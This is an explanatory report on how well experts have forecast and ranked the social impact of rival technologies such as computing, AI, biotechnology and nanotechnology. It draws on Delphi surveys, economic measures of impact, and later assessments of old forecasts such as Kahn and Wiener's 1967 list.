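# How well experts have ranked the future social impact of rival emerging technologies

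## What would it mean for a ranking of technologies to be right?

Technology forecasting predicts which technologies will appear, when, and how far they will spread. It became an organised discipline after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which fields would matter to its armed forces. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates the modern form to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed wartime technology for the Army Air Forces and suggested what to research next. Companies took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s. Japan has surveyed its experts about every five years since 1971, and several other governments have run their own exercises.

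Much of this effort is meant to help people compare technologies. A ministry that spends its research budget on one technology cannot spend it on another, so it wants to know which will change society more. Between about 1970 and 2010, experts had views on the prospects of personal computing, computer networks, artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre), and enough time has passed to judge how good those views were. That judgment depends on what the experts were predicting and which technologies they could choose from.

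### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who calls a technology "the future" may mean that it will exist one day, exist by a certain date, change how people live, or change how they live more than its rivals do. An *occurrence forecast* is a prediction that a technology will exist or be in use by some date. An *impact forecast* is a prediction of how much it will change people's lives, the economy or society. A *comparative ranking* is an ordering of several technologies by expected impact, made at one time and for one horizon. The National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting covers invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion, but not how much a technology will matter or whether it will matter more than another.

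A forecaster can correctly predict that a technology will arrive but be badly wrong about when. Yokoo (2011) recounts in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that early in 1997 Japanese experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells around 2015. Dolly, a sheep cloned in just that way, was announced almost immediately afterwards, in February 1997, nearly two decades ahead of their forecast. The accuracy of their predictions about the event and its date doesn't show how much cloning went on to matter.

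Forecasters can also correctly predict that a technology will arrive but misjudge its impact. *The forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) revolution* reviews forecasts made in 1995 for 2015. The forecaster had foreseen the general trend but undervalued its most important products, the internet and smartphones. Elon University (2020) revisited eight predictions about life in 2020 that experts had made between 2005 and 2011. Many were accurate, but experts who reviewed them thought the earlier rounds had vastly underrated the internet's effect on people's intelligence and emotional state. People could judge these forecasts of impact, but the forecasts concerned only the internet and did not compare its importance with that of another technology, such as gene therapy.

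Comparative claims appear in print, often in passing. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) class AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as general-purpose technologies, meaning that they are widely used, keep improving and prompt further inventions in the fields that use them. They add that neither biotechnology nor nanotechnology has AI's breadth of potential social and economic impact. This ranking may well be correct, but nobody could score it as it stands, because it comes with no time horizon and no measure of breadth.

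### Scoring an order

Suppose a panel did commit to a ranking of the five technologies by expected impact, with biotechnology first and AI last, and judges later agreed on how the five ranked in actual impact. Both orders below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Technology | Predicted rank | Outcome rank | Difference | Difference squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biotechnology | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
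| Nanotechnology | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Networks | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Personal computers | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| AI | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

A *rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree. It runs from 1 for the same order, through about 0 for no relation, to −1 for the exact reverse. The usual version, Spearman's coefficient, is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's two ranks. Here S is 30 and n is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 6×30/(5×24) = −0.5.

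Despite that poor score, the imaginary panel made only one mistake: it ranked the whole biological and material family above the whole computing family. It ordered each family correctly, with networks above personal computers, personal computers above AI, and biotechnology above nanotechnology. The coefficient cannot show that the error was confined to the order of the families. It also penalizes swapping the top two items as much as swapping the bottom two, although anyone dividing a budget cares far more about the top.

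One short list also proves little about the people who made it. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways. One order matches the outcome exactly, and four more differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, which scores 0.9. A random order would therefore score 0.9 or better 5 times in 120, or about 4% of the time. Another 27 orders score −0.5 or lower, so a random order would do at least as badly as this panel more than a fifth of the time. Longer lists give stronger evidence, and so do more panels if they are independent. Ten groups of experts who answered in the same year after reading the same reports are not independent, and their lists provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one list than of ten.

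### What the organisers settle before anyone votes

The *candidate list* is the set of technologies from which a ranking or shortlist is drawn, and changing it alone can greatly change the score. If the organisers of the imaginary exercise had left out nanotechnology, the same panel with the same opinions would have scored −0.2. If they had left out biotechnology as well, it would have scored a perfect 1.

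The breadth of each category matters just as much. Every successful computing product counts towards "computing", so that category can do well in a decade when "home terminals" fail. Real lists differ widely in breadth. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew 40 technologies from several governments' foresight exercises and grouped them under four fields, such as digital technologies and biotechnologies. *Cosmos 1.0 (2025)* sets that list beside its own 100 entries, many of them much narrower, such as edge computing, personalised medicine and small-scale power generation. A technology at the top of one list may have no counterpart on the other.

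In Japan's surveys, whether a forecast was judged correct could depend on how broadly its topic was worded. In 1992 the respondents expected that by 2004 an international ISDN network, a system for carrying digital data over telephone lines, would reach almost every country. The assessors later marked this as unrealised because another technology had taken its place. A car navigation device built around an optical-fibre gyrocompass was judged a failure for the same reason. Yet every survey from 1971 on had also included topics about services over a network, such as booking travel, buying goods and exchanging information, and Yokoo counts these among the successes, although no topic used the word "Internet". An expert who had ranked "computer networks" first in 1992 would therefore look far more prescient today than one who had ranked "ISDN" first, even though the two might have had the same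 future in mind.

The term "nanotechnology" is even more ambiguous. It covers both nanoscale materials and *molecular nanotechnology*, the proposed building of products atom by atom with molecular machines. A high rank for "nanotechnology" is a different claim under each meaning, and old forecasts do not always make clear which one the forecaster intended.

A ranking also needs a time horizon before it can be scored, because a technology that matures slowly and then matters a great deal can belong in different places over different periods. In 1977, Japanese experts expected that by 1993 there would be a practical way to prevent cancer cells from spreading through the body. Experts surveyed in 1992 expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel, and those surveyed in 2009 expected general clinical use by 2032. Such a treatment could deserve a place near the top of a sixty-year ranking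 and near the bottom of a fifteen-year one.

### The Delphi survey

Most of the expert opinion on record comes from *Delphi surveys*, in which respondents answer the same questions again after seeing how the group answered. For example, a hundred engineers each name the year in which they expect a practical solar car, see the median and spread of the answers, and then answer again. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed the method to avoid the problems of committees, where a forceful member can sway the rest and people go along with the prevailing view. Respondents stay anonymous, often give reasons for their answers, and see only a summary of what the others wrote. The rounds end when the answers converge or stop changing, or after a preset number, and the organisers report the median.

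The median gives the method its strength, but it also hides the few people who see something coming, and Yokoo attributes the miss over Dolly to this. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022), in *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, found that such surveys have about 2,000 participants on average and may contain up to about 450 items. That is too many for anyone to put in order. Respondents in surveys like Japan's instead give each topic an *importance rating*, a score for how much it matters, and a ranking appears only when somebody sorts the scores afterwards.

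### Calibration, base rates and omissions

Forecasters are well *calibrated* if events happen about as often as they predict, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration is desirable, but it doesn't by itself produce a ranking. If one new technology in five succeeds, a forecaster who gives every candidate a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't ranked any of them above another.

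A *base rate* is how often a random pick from the same candidates would have succeeded. If nine in ten of the technologies on a list were going to succeed, an expert who picks winners nine times in ten has shown no skill. The base rate depends on which candidates are in the pool, as Gracia (2026) shows with medical research in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*. Gracia counted a topic as a success if the number of papers on it per year at least tripled within three years and reached 100. Out of 120 random picks from all the topics in the data, 1.8 would succeed on average, compared with 26.7 out of 120 from a pool already narrowed to promising candidates. A list of 120 topics with 27 successes is therefore fifteen times better than chance if the picks are compared with all topics, but no better than chance if they are compared with the narrowed pool. The result also depends on the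 time allowed. With four years instead of three, the advantage of Gracia's own detection program over chance fell from 3.1 times to 2.5.

Gracia applied the same test to eight research funders in Europe and the United States, using up to twenty topics a year that appeared in the most grants from each funder. Depending on the funder, between 20.8% and 35.8% of these topics took off, compared with 22.3% of random picks. The UK's national research funder and the European Commission did best, while the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation scored slightly below chance, by a margin small enough to be noise. This is weak evidence about foresight. Growth in the number of papers is very different from social impact, a funder may back a topic for reasons other than expected growth, and the matching relied on exact names that grant texts may not use. Gracia also has a competing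 product to promote. But the result does show that a hit rate can look respectable and still be close to what chance would give.

An *omission* is a technology that proved important but was not on the list. A list from 1970 without the personal computer would contain one, however well it ordered everything else. Rank correlation does not detect omissions, because it compares only items that appear in both orders. Some omissions come from the way people build a list. *Cosmos 1.0* relied on a model of Wikipedia's text that stops in 2018, and it acknowledges that its lists may lack concepts that emerged later. Other omissions occur because a panel cannot imagine the technology. Yokoo concedes that the Japanese surveys may have missed important technologies altogether.

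### How few direct tests exist

No known study has taken an expert ranking of broad technologies, such as computing and biotechnology, from a known date and correlated it with the technologies' later impact. The track record has to be pieced together from old forecasts, importance ratings, published lists and experiments on forecasting methods, none of which was designed for this purpose.

Most evaluators have scored whether the forecast developments happened. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon (2018)* is typical, with 81% of the forecasts it assessed at least partly correct. Groups of experts reviewed the first five Japanese surveys and judged about 70% of the topics fully or partly realised. They did not compare predicted years with actual ones, since the actual year was often hard to determine. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret, because the organisers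 sometimes listed incompatible technologies as alternative futures, which could not all come true.

Japan is unusual in checking its past forecasts. In September 2026, Gracia looked for commercial providers or public programmes that publish assessments of their own past lists of emerging topics and found none. The World Economic Forum (2023) looked back over the 100 technologies from ten years of its annual "Top 10", but the writer picked out some of the biggest successes, which would make any list look good. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) call a direct comparison of foresight with outcomes "usually very difficult", but they made one for medical devices after five years and found both false alarms and misses. In the Delphi that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran to set priorities for research on AI forecasting, validating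 existing forecasts ranked among the most important topics.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from health care, where officials must decide which new drugs and devices deserve early attention. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, examined the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which predicted whether each technology would have a significant impact. Three to five years after the predictions, other experts judged each technology's impact. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies judged significant and correctly passed over 73% of the rest, but only 14% of those it flagged were judged significant.

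The gap arises because few of the technologies turned out to be important. The published figures imply only about 6%, or 60 in every 1,000. The centre would flag about 43 of those 60, along with some 250 of the 940 minor ones, so roughly one flag in seven would be right. Flagged technologies were still more than twice as likely to be important as technologies overall, and 98% of those not flagged turned out to be minor. The sample held so few important technologies that the true share the centre flagged, estimated at 71%, could lie anywhere between 36% and 92%. Early warnings may also make the centre's record look worse, as Simpson and colleagues point out, because a health service that hears of a costly device in time can limit its spread.

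Checks of this kind are rare even in medicine. In *Past speculations of the future*, Doos, Packer and colleagues (2016) reviewed how people forecast health technologies, and their initial searches found only two studies of accuracy. In one, cancer specialists were good at identifying new drugs that would make little difference, but they missed 37% of those that needed official guidance. This result and the British one suggest that experts can rule out unpromising candidates more reliably than they can pick winners, which is partly to be expected when winners are few. Neither study tested whether the experts could rank the winners.

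Conservation offers a model for grading a shortlist by impact. In 2009 a group of specialists chose 15 little-known issues that might affect the world's biodiversity, several of them technologies. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed all 15. They judged that five, including synthetic meat and mobile sensing, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had a low effect and three had not emerged. The exercise lacks a base rate, because nobody graded the issues that the group had considered and rejected.

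The Japanese assessors came close to testing importance ratings on a large scale. They compared the ratings with whether the topics came true, and found that topics respondents had rated as less important generally came true less often. Yokoo notes that the exceptions were mainly in information and communication technology, where some topics with low ratings came true anyway. The assessors did not examine whether the topics with the highest ratings went on to change Japan the most.

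## How can we tell afterwards which technologies mattered most?

To check whether the highest-rated topics changed Japan the most, the assessors would have needed a way to measure change. Economists and historians have devised several. Some compare the world with a technology to the world without it, others track how far it has spread, and one academy asked a committee to judge. The results depend heavily on the method and its assumptions. Estimates of what railroads were worth to the United States in 1890 range from under 5% of national output to 27%, depending on what economists assume would have happened without them.

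### The cost of doing without

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference a technology made compared with what people would have used instead. The economic historian Robert Fogel made the best-known attempt to measure it in the 1960s, when many historians thought it obvious that railroads had created the modern American economy. Fogel objected that universal use doesn't prove high value. If trains had been slightly cheaper than canal boats and otherwise just as good, they would have taken all the traffic but left the country barely richer.

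Fogel's measure, *social savings*, is how much more society would have to pay to do everything it now uses a technology for if that technology didn't exist. *Social Savings* (Leunig, 2010) gives the formula as (P₀ − P₁) × Q₁, where P₀ is the price under the old technology, P₁ is the price under the new one, and Q₁ is the quantity used under the new one. If a million people each pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

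The estimated saving from the railroads depended mostly on what they were compared with. If wagons had been the only other way to move goods, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. But the United States also had canals, and Fogel put the upper limit for freight at 4.7% of gross national product. Albert Fishlow, another economic historian, estimated about twice that for the same railroads.

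The formula can be badly wrong in either direction. It assumes that people would have bought just as much at the old price, so it greatly overstates the gain when prices collapse. If demand halves whenever the price doubles, Leunig calculates that when the price falls to a tenth of its old level, the true gain to consumers is only 26% of the social saving. For a thousandfold fall, the same calculation gives less than 1%. The cost of computing has fallen more than a thousandfold, so social savings would rank computing far above almost any rival.

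The error can also go the other way, because cheap transport let other industries grow. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimate that without railroads, but with the same population, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower, on top of a direct loss of 2.7% that they take from Fogel. If fewer people had settled in the poorer country, they estimate that the loss would have reached 27%. They also find that the extra canals Fogel imagined would have made up little of the loss.

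Social savings are harder still to compare across technologies. Leunig compares two respected estimates for Britain, which value steam engines at about 0.2% of national income in 1800 and toll roads at at least 1.65% in 1815. Steam had barely begun to spread by then, so few people would conclude that toll roads mattered eight times as much. Estimates also vary by country. Using the same method for both, one historian valued cinema in 1938 at 2.3% of GDP in the United States and 0.32% in Britain, where live entertainment was much cheaper.

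### What people would accept to give it up

*Consumer surplus* is the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70 gains $30. Leunig considers consumer surplus the best measure of a new technology's worth because it doesn't assume that people would buy the same amount at any price. It is hard to calculate for email or web search, which most people get free.

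Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, measured how much people value online services by offering them money to stop using them. Each participant accepted or refused a single offer, such as $50 to give up Facebook for a month. The amount varied across thousands of people, which showed how many would keep the service at each price. In one version, the researchers enforced the choice of one respondent in every 200, checking that those who took the money stayed off Facebook. This gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

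In a larger survey, without real payments, they asked Americans about losing whole categories of service for a year. The median person in 2017 wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps, but only $322 for social media and $155 for instant messaging. These figures are not robust, since European students in a separate laboratory test wanted a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp, a single messaging service, for one month. Many people also need search and email for work. Someone who gives up search while colleagues keep it is at a disadvantage that nobody would suffer in a world without search engines, so the survey doesn't quite measure what Fogel wanted to measure.

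In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users how much they would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by the number of users, this comes to $172 billion a year in the United States alone, while consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on such tools in 2025. A technology's revenue is therefore a poor guide to its value. Nguyen's running update of the surveys, also titled *What is generative AI worth?*, put the total at $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

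In March 2026, the median user would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month, or less than $140 a year. The median American wanted more than that to give up instant messaging in 2017. The average for chatbots is much higher because a minority value them highly, and 12% of respondents refused even the top offer of $500. The estimate also leaves out gains to businesses, harms to third parties and any change in the pace of scientific discovery. The last omission is serious because AI systems are now proving new theorems.

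The method works worst for technologies that users don't choose or can't see. A vaccine also protects people who didn't take it. Someone with a nanoscale coating on their glasses may not know it is there, and so couldn't say what they would want in return for giving it up.

### Productivity growth

Productivity statistics cover the whole economy, including uses that consumers never see. In *growth accounting*, economists split a country's growth into contributions from labour, different kinds of capital and greater efficiency, and credit a technology with its share. Leunig points out that this method implicitly treats the resources used for the technology as if they would otherwise have been idle. It therefore always gives a larger figure than social savings.

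GDP misses free services almost entirely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in 2019 that the information sector's official share of the US economy was about 4 to 5% in 2016, the same as 35 years earlier. GDP also leaves out most of the value of a longer life, which puts medicine at a disadvantage when technologies are compared this way.

The answer also depends on when we judge. *General purpose technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares the spread of electricity from 1894 to 1930 with that of information technology from 1971. Productivity growth tended to be lower in both periods than in others, and it slowed at the start of each. An economist who judged either technology by its first decade would have badly underrated it. In the United States, productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, about twenty years after the first personal computers went on sale.

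AI may be at a similar stage. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first found no sign of AI in national productivity figures, but changed position in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. This much-quoted figure is itself a forecast, so nobody can use it to score other forecasts.

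### General-purpose technologies

Some economists ask whether a technology is general-purpose instead of estimating its value in money. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995) gives three criteria: wide use, continuing improvement and a spur to further invention. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors, digital technology and the internet as examples.

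The test for general-purpose technologies separates those that pass from those that don't, and most of the comparisons people care about are between technologies that pass. Measuring each criterion separately does not settle their order, because a technology can rank higher on one criterion and lower on another. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries than information technology, while the price of information technology fell much faster. Which of the two is more general-purpose depends on whether spread or improvement, measured here by falling prices, counts for more.

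Knowing that a technology passes the test also doesn't tell us much about the size of its impact. DeSantis (2024), in *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?*, concludes that AI already qualifies, but acknowledges that scholars have not reached a consensus. DeSantis also quotes the economist Robert Gordon, who wrote in 2000 that surfing the internet had raised living standards far less than electric light had. Gordon could be right even if both technologies pass. Economists have mostly applied the label decades later, and whether they could apply it early enough to help a forecaster is a separate question.

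### Counting mentions

A newer approach tracks many technologies at once through the words that inventors and companies use. Bloom, Hassan and colleagues (2021), in *The diffusion of disruptive technologies*, split the text of about three million US patents into two-word phrases. They discarded phrases that already appeared in a sample of English from before 1970 and kept those that appeared in heavily cited patents, which left 35,063. They then searched the transcripts of more than 320,000 earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer investors' questions. They kept a phrase only if it came up in more than 100 calls and at least ten times as often in its peak year as in 2002.

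Only 305 phrases passed, led by "mobile devices", "machine learning" and "cloud computing". The researchers used these to compile a list of 29 technologies, partly by hand, and found that 13 million of roughly 200 million job advertisements mentioned them.

This measure comes closer than anything else to ranking outcomes across fields, since it covers solar power and a class of cancer drugs as well as computing. But the tenfold rule excludes technologies that executives already discussed often in 2002, so it cannot rank the personal computer or the internet. The count can also fall as a technology succeeds. Mentions of touchscreens rose and then fell, presumably because every competitor had them. The job advertisements show the jobs a technology created but not those it destroyed.

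*The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) reports that hiring for a new technology begins in a few places and takes around 50 years to spread fully across the United States.

### Use, novelty and reputation

All 29 of those technologies are on the list partly because they were new. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that this preference for novelty distorts the whole subject. He thinks historians should study when technologies were used, but they focus on invention and so treat a technology as important when hardly anybody had it. Bicycles, corrugated iron and horses get little attention, although millions of people depended on them well into the twentieth century. In Edgerton's view, horses contributed more to Nazi Germany's conquests than the V-2 rocket did.

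Edgerton, like Fogel, judges a technology's importance by asking what the alternatives were and how much worse they would have been. He doesn't think wide use alone proves importance. The argument also applies to the choice of candidates, since a panel that ranks only "emerging" technologies can't conclude that something old, such as better sewers, will matter more over the same period.

In 1999 the US National Academy of Engineering asked professional societies to nominate the century's greatest engineering achievements, judged by their contribution to the quality of life, and Edgerton might partly approve of the resulting list. Nineteenth-century inventions were eligible because their impact came later, according to the announcement carried by SpaceNews. Electrification is first on the list (National Academy of Engineering, 2009), followed by the automobile, the airplane and water supply.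 Computers are eighth, the internet 13th, health technologies 16th and high-performance materials 20th. At a forum summarised in the National Academies' *The Past Half Century of Engineering* (2015), the engineer Robert Lucky pointed out that four of the top five were already well under way in 1914.

The committee's ranking may have depended partly on how it grouped technologies. Physics Today's *Engineers Proclaim Top Achievements of 20th Century* (2000) reports that the committee received 105 nominations, cut them to 48, and merged many of these into 29 categories before choosing 20. Bridges, tunnels and roads became "highways", while electronics, computers, telephones, radio and television, and the internet took five separate places. If the committee had merged those five, "information technology" might have challenged electrification for first place. The chair, a former presidential science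 adviser, pushed for space technology to be ranked first, but it finished 12th.

When the American Society of Mechanical Engineers polled its members, they put the Apollo programme first instead, according to Scientific American's *Mechanical Wonders of the Modern World* (2000). The Academy's list is still useful because its committee ranked unlike technologies by their effect on people's lives, as the forecasters in this report were supposed to do. But it is the considered opinion of a group of engineers in 1999, when the web was less than ten years old.

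### The five cases in late 2026

Nobody has estimated social savings for all five technologies on a common basis, so the table shows results for the other measures. Nanotechnology has two rows because the two things the word refers to have turned out so differently. The Academy's categories match biotechnology and nanotechnology only loosely.

| Technology | Value to users | Productivity | General-purpose criteria | Spread | Academy's rank, 1999 |
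| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal computing | No separate estimate | Gains came about 20 years late | Met | Too common by 2002 for Bloom and colleagues to count | 8 (all computers) |
| Networks | Median of $17,530 a year for search and $8,414 for email (US, 2017) | Shares the gains of computing | Met | "Cloud computing" among the top three phrases | 13 (internet) |
| AI | Median under $140 a year, total $183 billion (US chatbot users, 2026) | First signs in 2026 | Probably met, but disputed | "Machine learning" among the top three phrases; 49% of US adults use chatbots | Not listed |
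| Biotechnology | No comparable estimate; large gains in health | Mostly outside the statistics | Disputed | mRNA vaccines very wide, gene editing narrow | 16 (health technologies) |
| Nanotechnology: materials | Hidden inside other products | No separate estimate | Disputed | Wide but hard to see | 20 (high-performance materials) |
| Nanotechnology: molecular machines | None | None | Not met | No industry uses them | Not listed |

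Five technologies make ten pairs, and few of those pairs keep the same order on every measure of impact. The safest results are for molecular nanotechnology, or atom-by-atom manufacturing, which ranks below the other four on every measure. A panel in 1990 that ranked it above networks for the following thirty years was therefore wrong by any measure.

Nanoscale materials are harder to rank. They come below computing and networks on the Academy's list, and few people would say they use them. But modern chips have nanoscale parts, and mRNA vaccines use tiny fatty particles to get into cells. If both count as nanotechnology, much of computing, AI and recent biotechnology would not exist without it.

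Networks also rank ahead of AI for now. The median American wanted over a hundred times as much money to give up search engines in 2017 as to give up chatbots in 2026, a wide gap even allowing for differences between the surveys. Personal computing probably leads AI too, although the evidence is thinner because nobody has estimated its value separately. AI leads on speed of adoption. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. The Richmond Fed notes that people and businesses have taken up AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet at comparable stages.

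Even the current use of AI is uncertain. The US Census Bureau's survey found about 17% of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025. The Census Bureau's sample represents all American firms, nearly all of them small, and the two surveys may also have defined "use" differently.

Whether personal computing or networks rank higher depends on the measure. The Academy placed computers five places above the internet, whereas the surveys of digital services make the network look more valuable. There may be no right answer, because each needs the other. Someone without any kind of computer can't use email, and for many people a computer without a connection would lose most of its worth. A counterfactual test would credit both with much of the same value, and adding the two figures would count that value twice.

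Biotechnology is the hardest to place against the three forms of computing. Covid-19 vaccines saved millions of lives, so biotechnology could well rank first by lives saved. It would rank much lower by productivity or users' stated valuations, mainly because those methods barely measure health. Asking Fogel's question reduces the credit due to mRNA in particular, since other kinds of Covid-19 vaccine would have prevented some of the same deaths. Gene editing has reached far fewer people. Regulators first approved a treatment based on the CRISPR editing method in late 2023, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder, so most of the effects of gene editing are still to come.

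AI's final rank is still unsettled for the same reason. An evaluator can already score a 1990 ranking that looked twenty years ahead, and AI belongs near the bottom. If the ranking covers impact through 2026, AI belongs somewhere in the middle, above molecular nanotechnology and below networks. Nobody can yet score a ranking that runs to 2050. If hiring for a new technology takes 50 years to spread, machine learning is less than halfway through, and an evaluator who settled on its rank today could repeat the mistake of judging steam by its value in 1800.

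## Are forecasts better for some technologies than for others?

Researchers have checked several large collections of forecasts from earlier decades that have since come due. Most of these forecasts were about whether a technology would arrive. Forecasts about computers have come true more often than most, while forecasts of technologies' effects on society have come true less often than forecasts of the technologies themselves.

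### Effects are harder to predict than inventions

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made in those years about new technologies and their effects. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't help. People who expected no change did about as well as those who expected change.

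Predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies. This difference matters more for rankings than the overall score does, because ranking technologies by impact means comparing their effects. Someone in 1900 who correctly expected both cars and telephones to become common would still have had to judge what each would do to cities, shops and family life in order to rank them. Errors in those judgments can change the order if they are larger for one technology than for another. A forecaster who underrates every technology by half still gets the order right, but one who underrates the car by half and the telephone by nine-tenths may not.

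Social impact is hard to forecast partly because people find uses for a technology that its first observers didn't think of. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, an article on the views of the economist Nathan Rosenberg, recounts that Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. Bell had already built a telephone, so the company didn't have to predict whether anyone could.

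A more recent count supports Wise's finding. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* presents scores that the research firm Arb produced for Karnofsky, covering predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose writers famous for their stories so that their fame wouldn't depend on how well their predictions had turned out. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and separated predictions of what technology would be able to do from predictions of how it would interact with the economy or culture. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous results. The last column is Arb's totals minus its technology-only figures.

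| Writer | Correct about what technology could do | Correct about technology and the economy or culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did worse on effects, although Clarke's gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. The scoring was quick and rough. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the writer's average horizon. Predictions about culture may also be harder to mark as correct. Still, Arb's scorers and Wise reached the same result studying different forecasters and mostly different decades.

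Evaluators have tended to avoid assessing forecasts of a technology's effects, for practical reasons. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* recommends checking whether a technology is ready for use, because that is much easier and more objective than judging its impact. Impact probably is harder to judge, but as a result the best data we have on differences between fields concern forecasts of readiness rather than impact.

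### The hundred innovations of 1967

The best-known collection of forecasts is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The innovations are numbered but not ranked. Uses for lasers are number 1, and "pervasive business use of computers" is number 74.

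Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities judge the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the scale they used:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true
3. "Not yet": it might still happen
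4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?": the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, business computing, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation (whether for hours or days or for months or years), nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

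This pass mark is strict enough that one judge can make a forecast fail. If seven judges rate a forecast "okay" and the eighth says "not yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. A vaguely worded forecast, on which judges are likely to disagree, can therefore fail even if most of them think it came true. But the strict pass mark doesn't seem to have lowered the total by much. The futurist Andy Hines, who had expected a better result, judged the same list alone and found that 49% of the forecasts had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close.

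The accuracy of the forecasts on this list varied widely between fields. Albright sorted them into nine groups and found that about 80% were correct in computers and communication, while no other group did better than about 50%. Nokia's summary of the study, also titled *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), lists the other groups as transport and infrastructure, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

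The economist John Kay reread the Hudson Institute's predictions and had much the same impression. The futurists had foreseen fax machines, instant credit checks and perhaps even pocket phones. Outside electronics, they had expected personal flying platforms, travel between planets, programmed dreams, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities. Even in electronics, they missed the personal computer. They didn't expect parts to become so small and processing so cheap. They imagined people using terminals connected to a giant central machine.

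### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener described their confidence without giving a probability for each item. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each item had "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 items to come true. About 45 did, which is extreme overconfidence. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review of early experiments in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions of medium or greater difficulty. When they said they were 90% sure, they were right 70 to 80% of the time.

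They may also have meant that 90 to 95% of the items each had a good chance of happening, and Muehlhauser suggests that "a great likelihood" could have meant as little as 65%. Even then, they should have expected 58 or 59 successes from 90 items, which is more than they got.

Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because of a second list in the same book. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each of the hundred items on the first list a probability above 83%.

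This evidence is limited. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, although it is full of statements that look like predictions. Many items are vague. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred innovations, so there is no baseline for judging whether 45% was a good score. But Kahn and Wiener were overconfident whether the questions were easy or hard, because they expected 90 successes and got 45.

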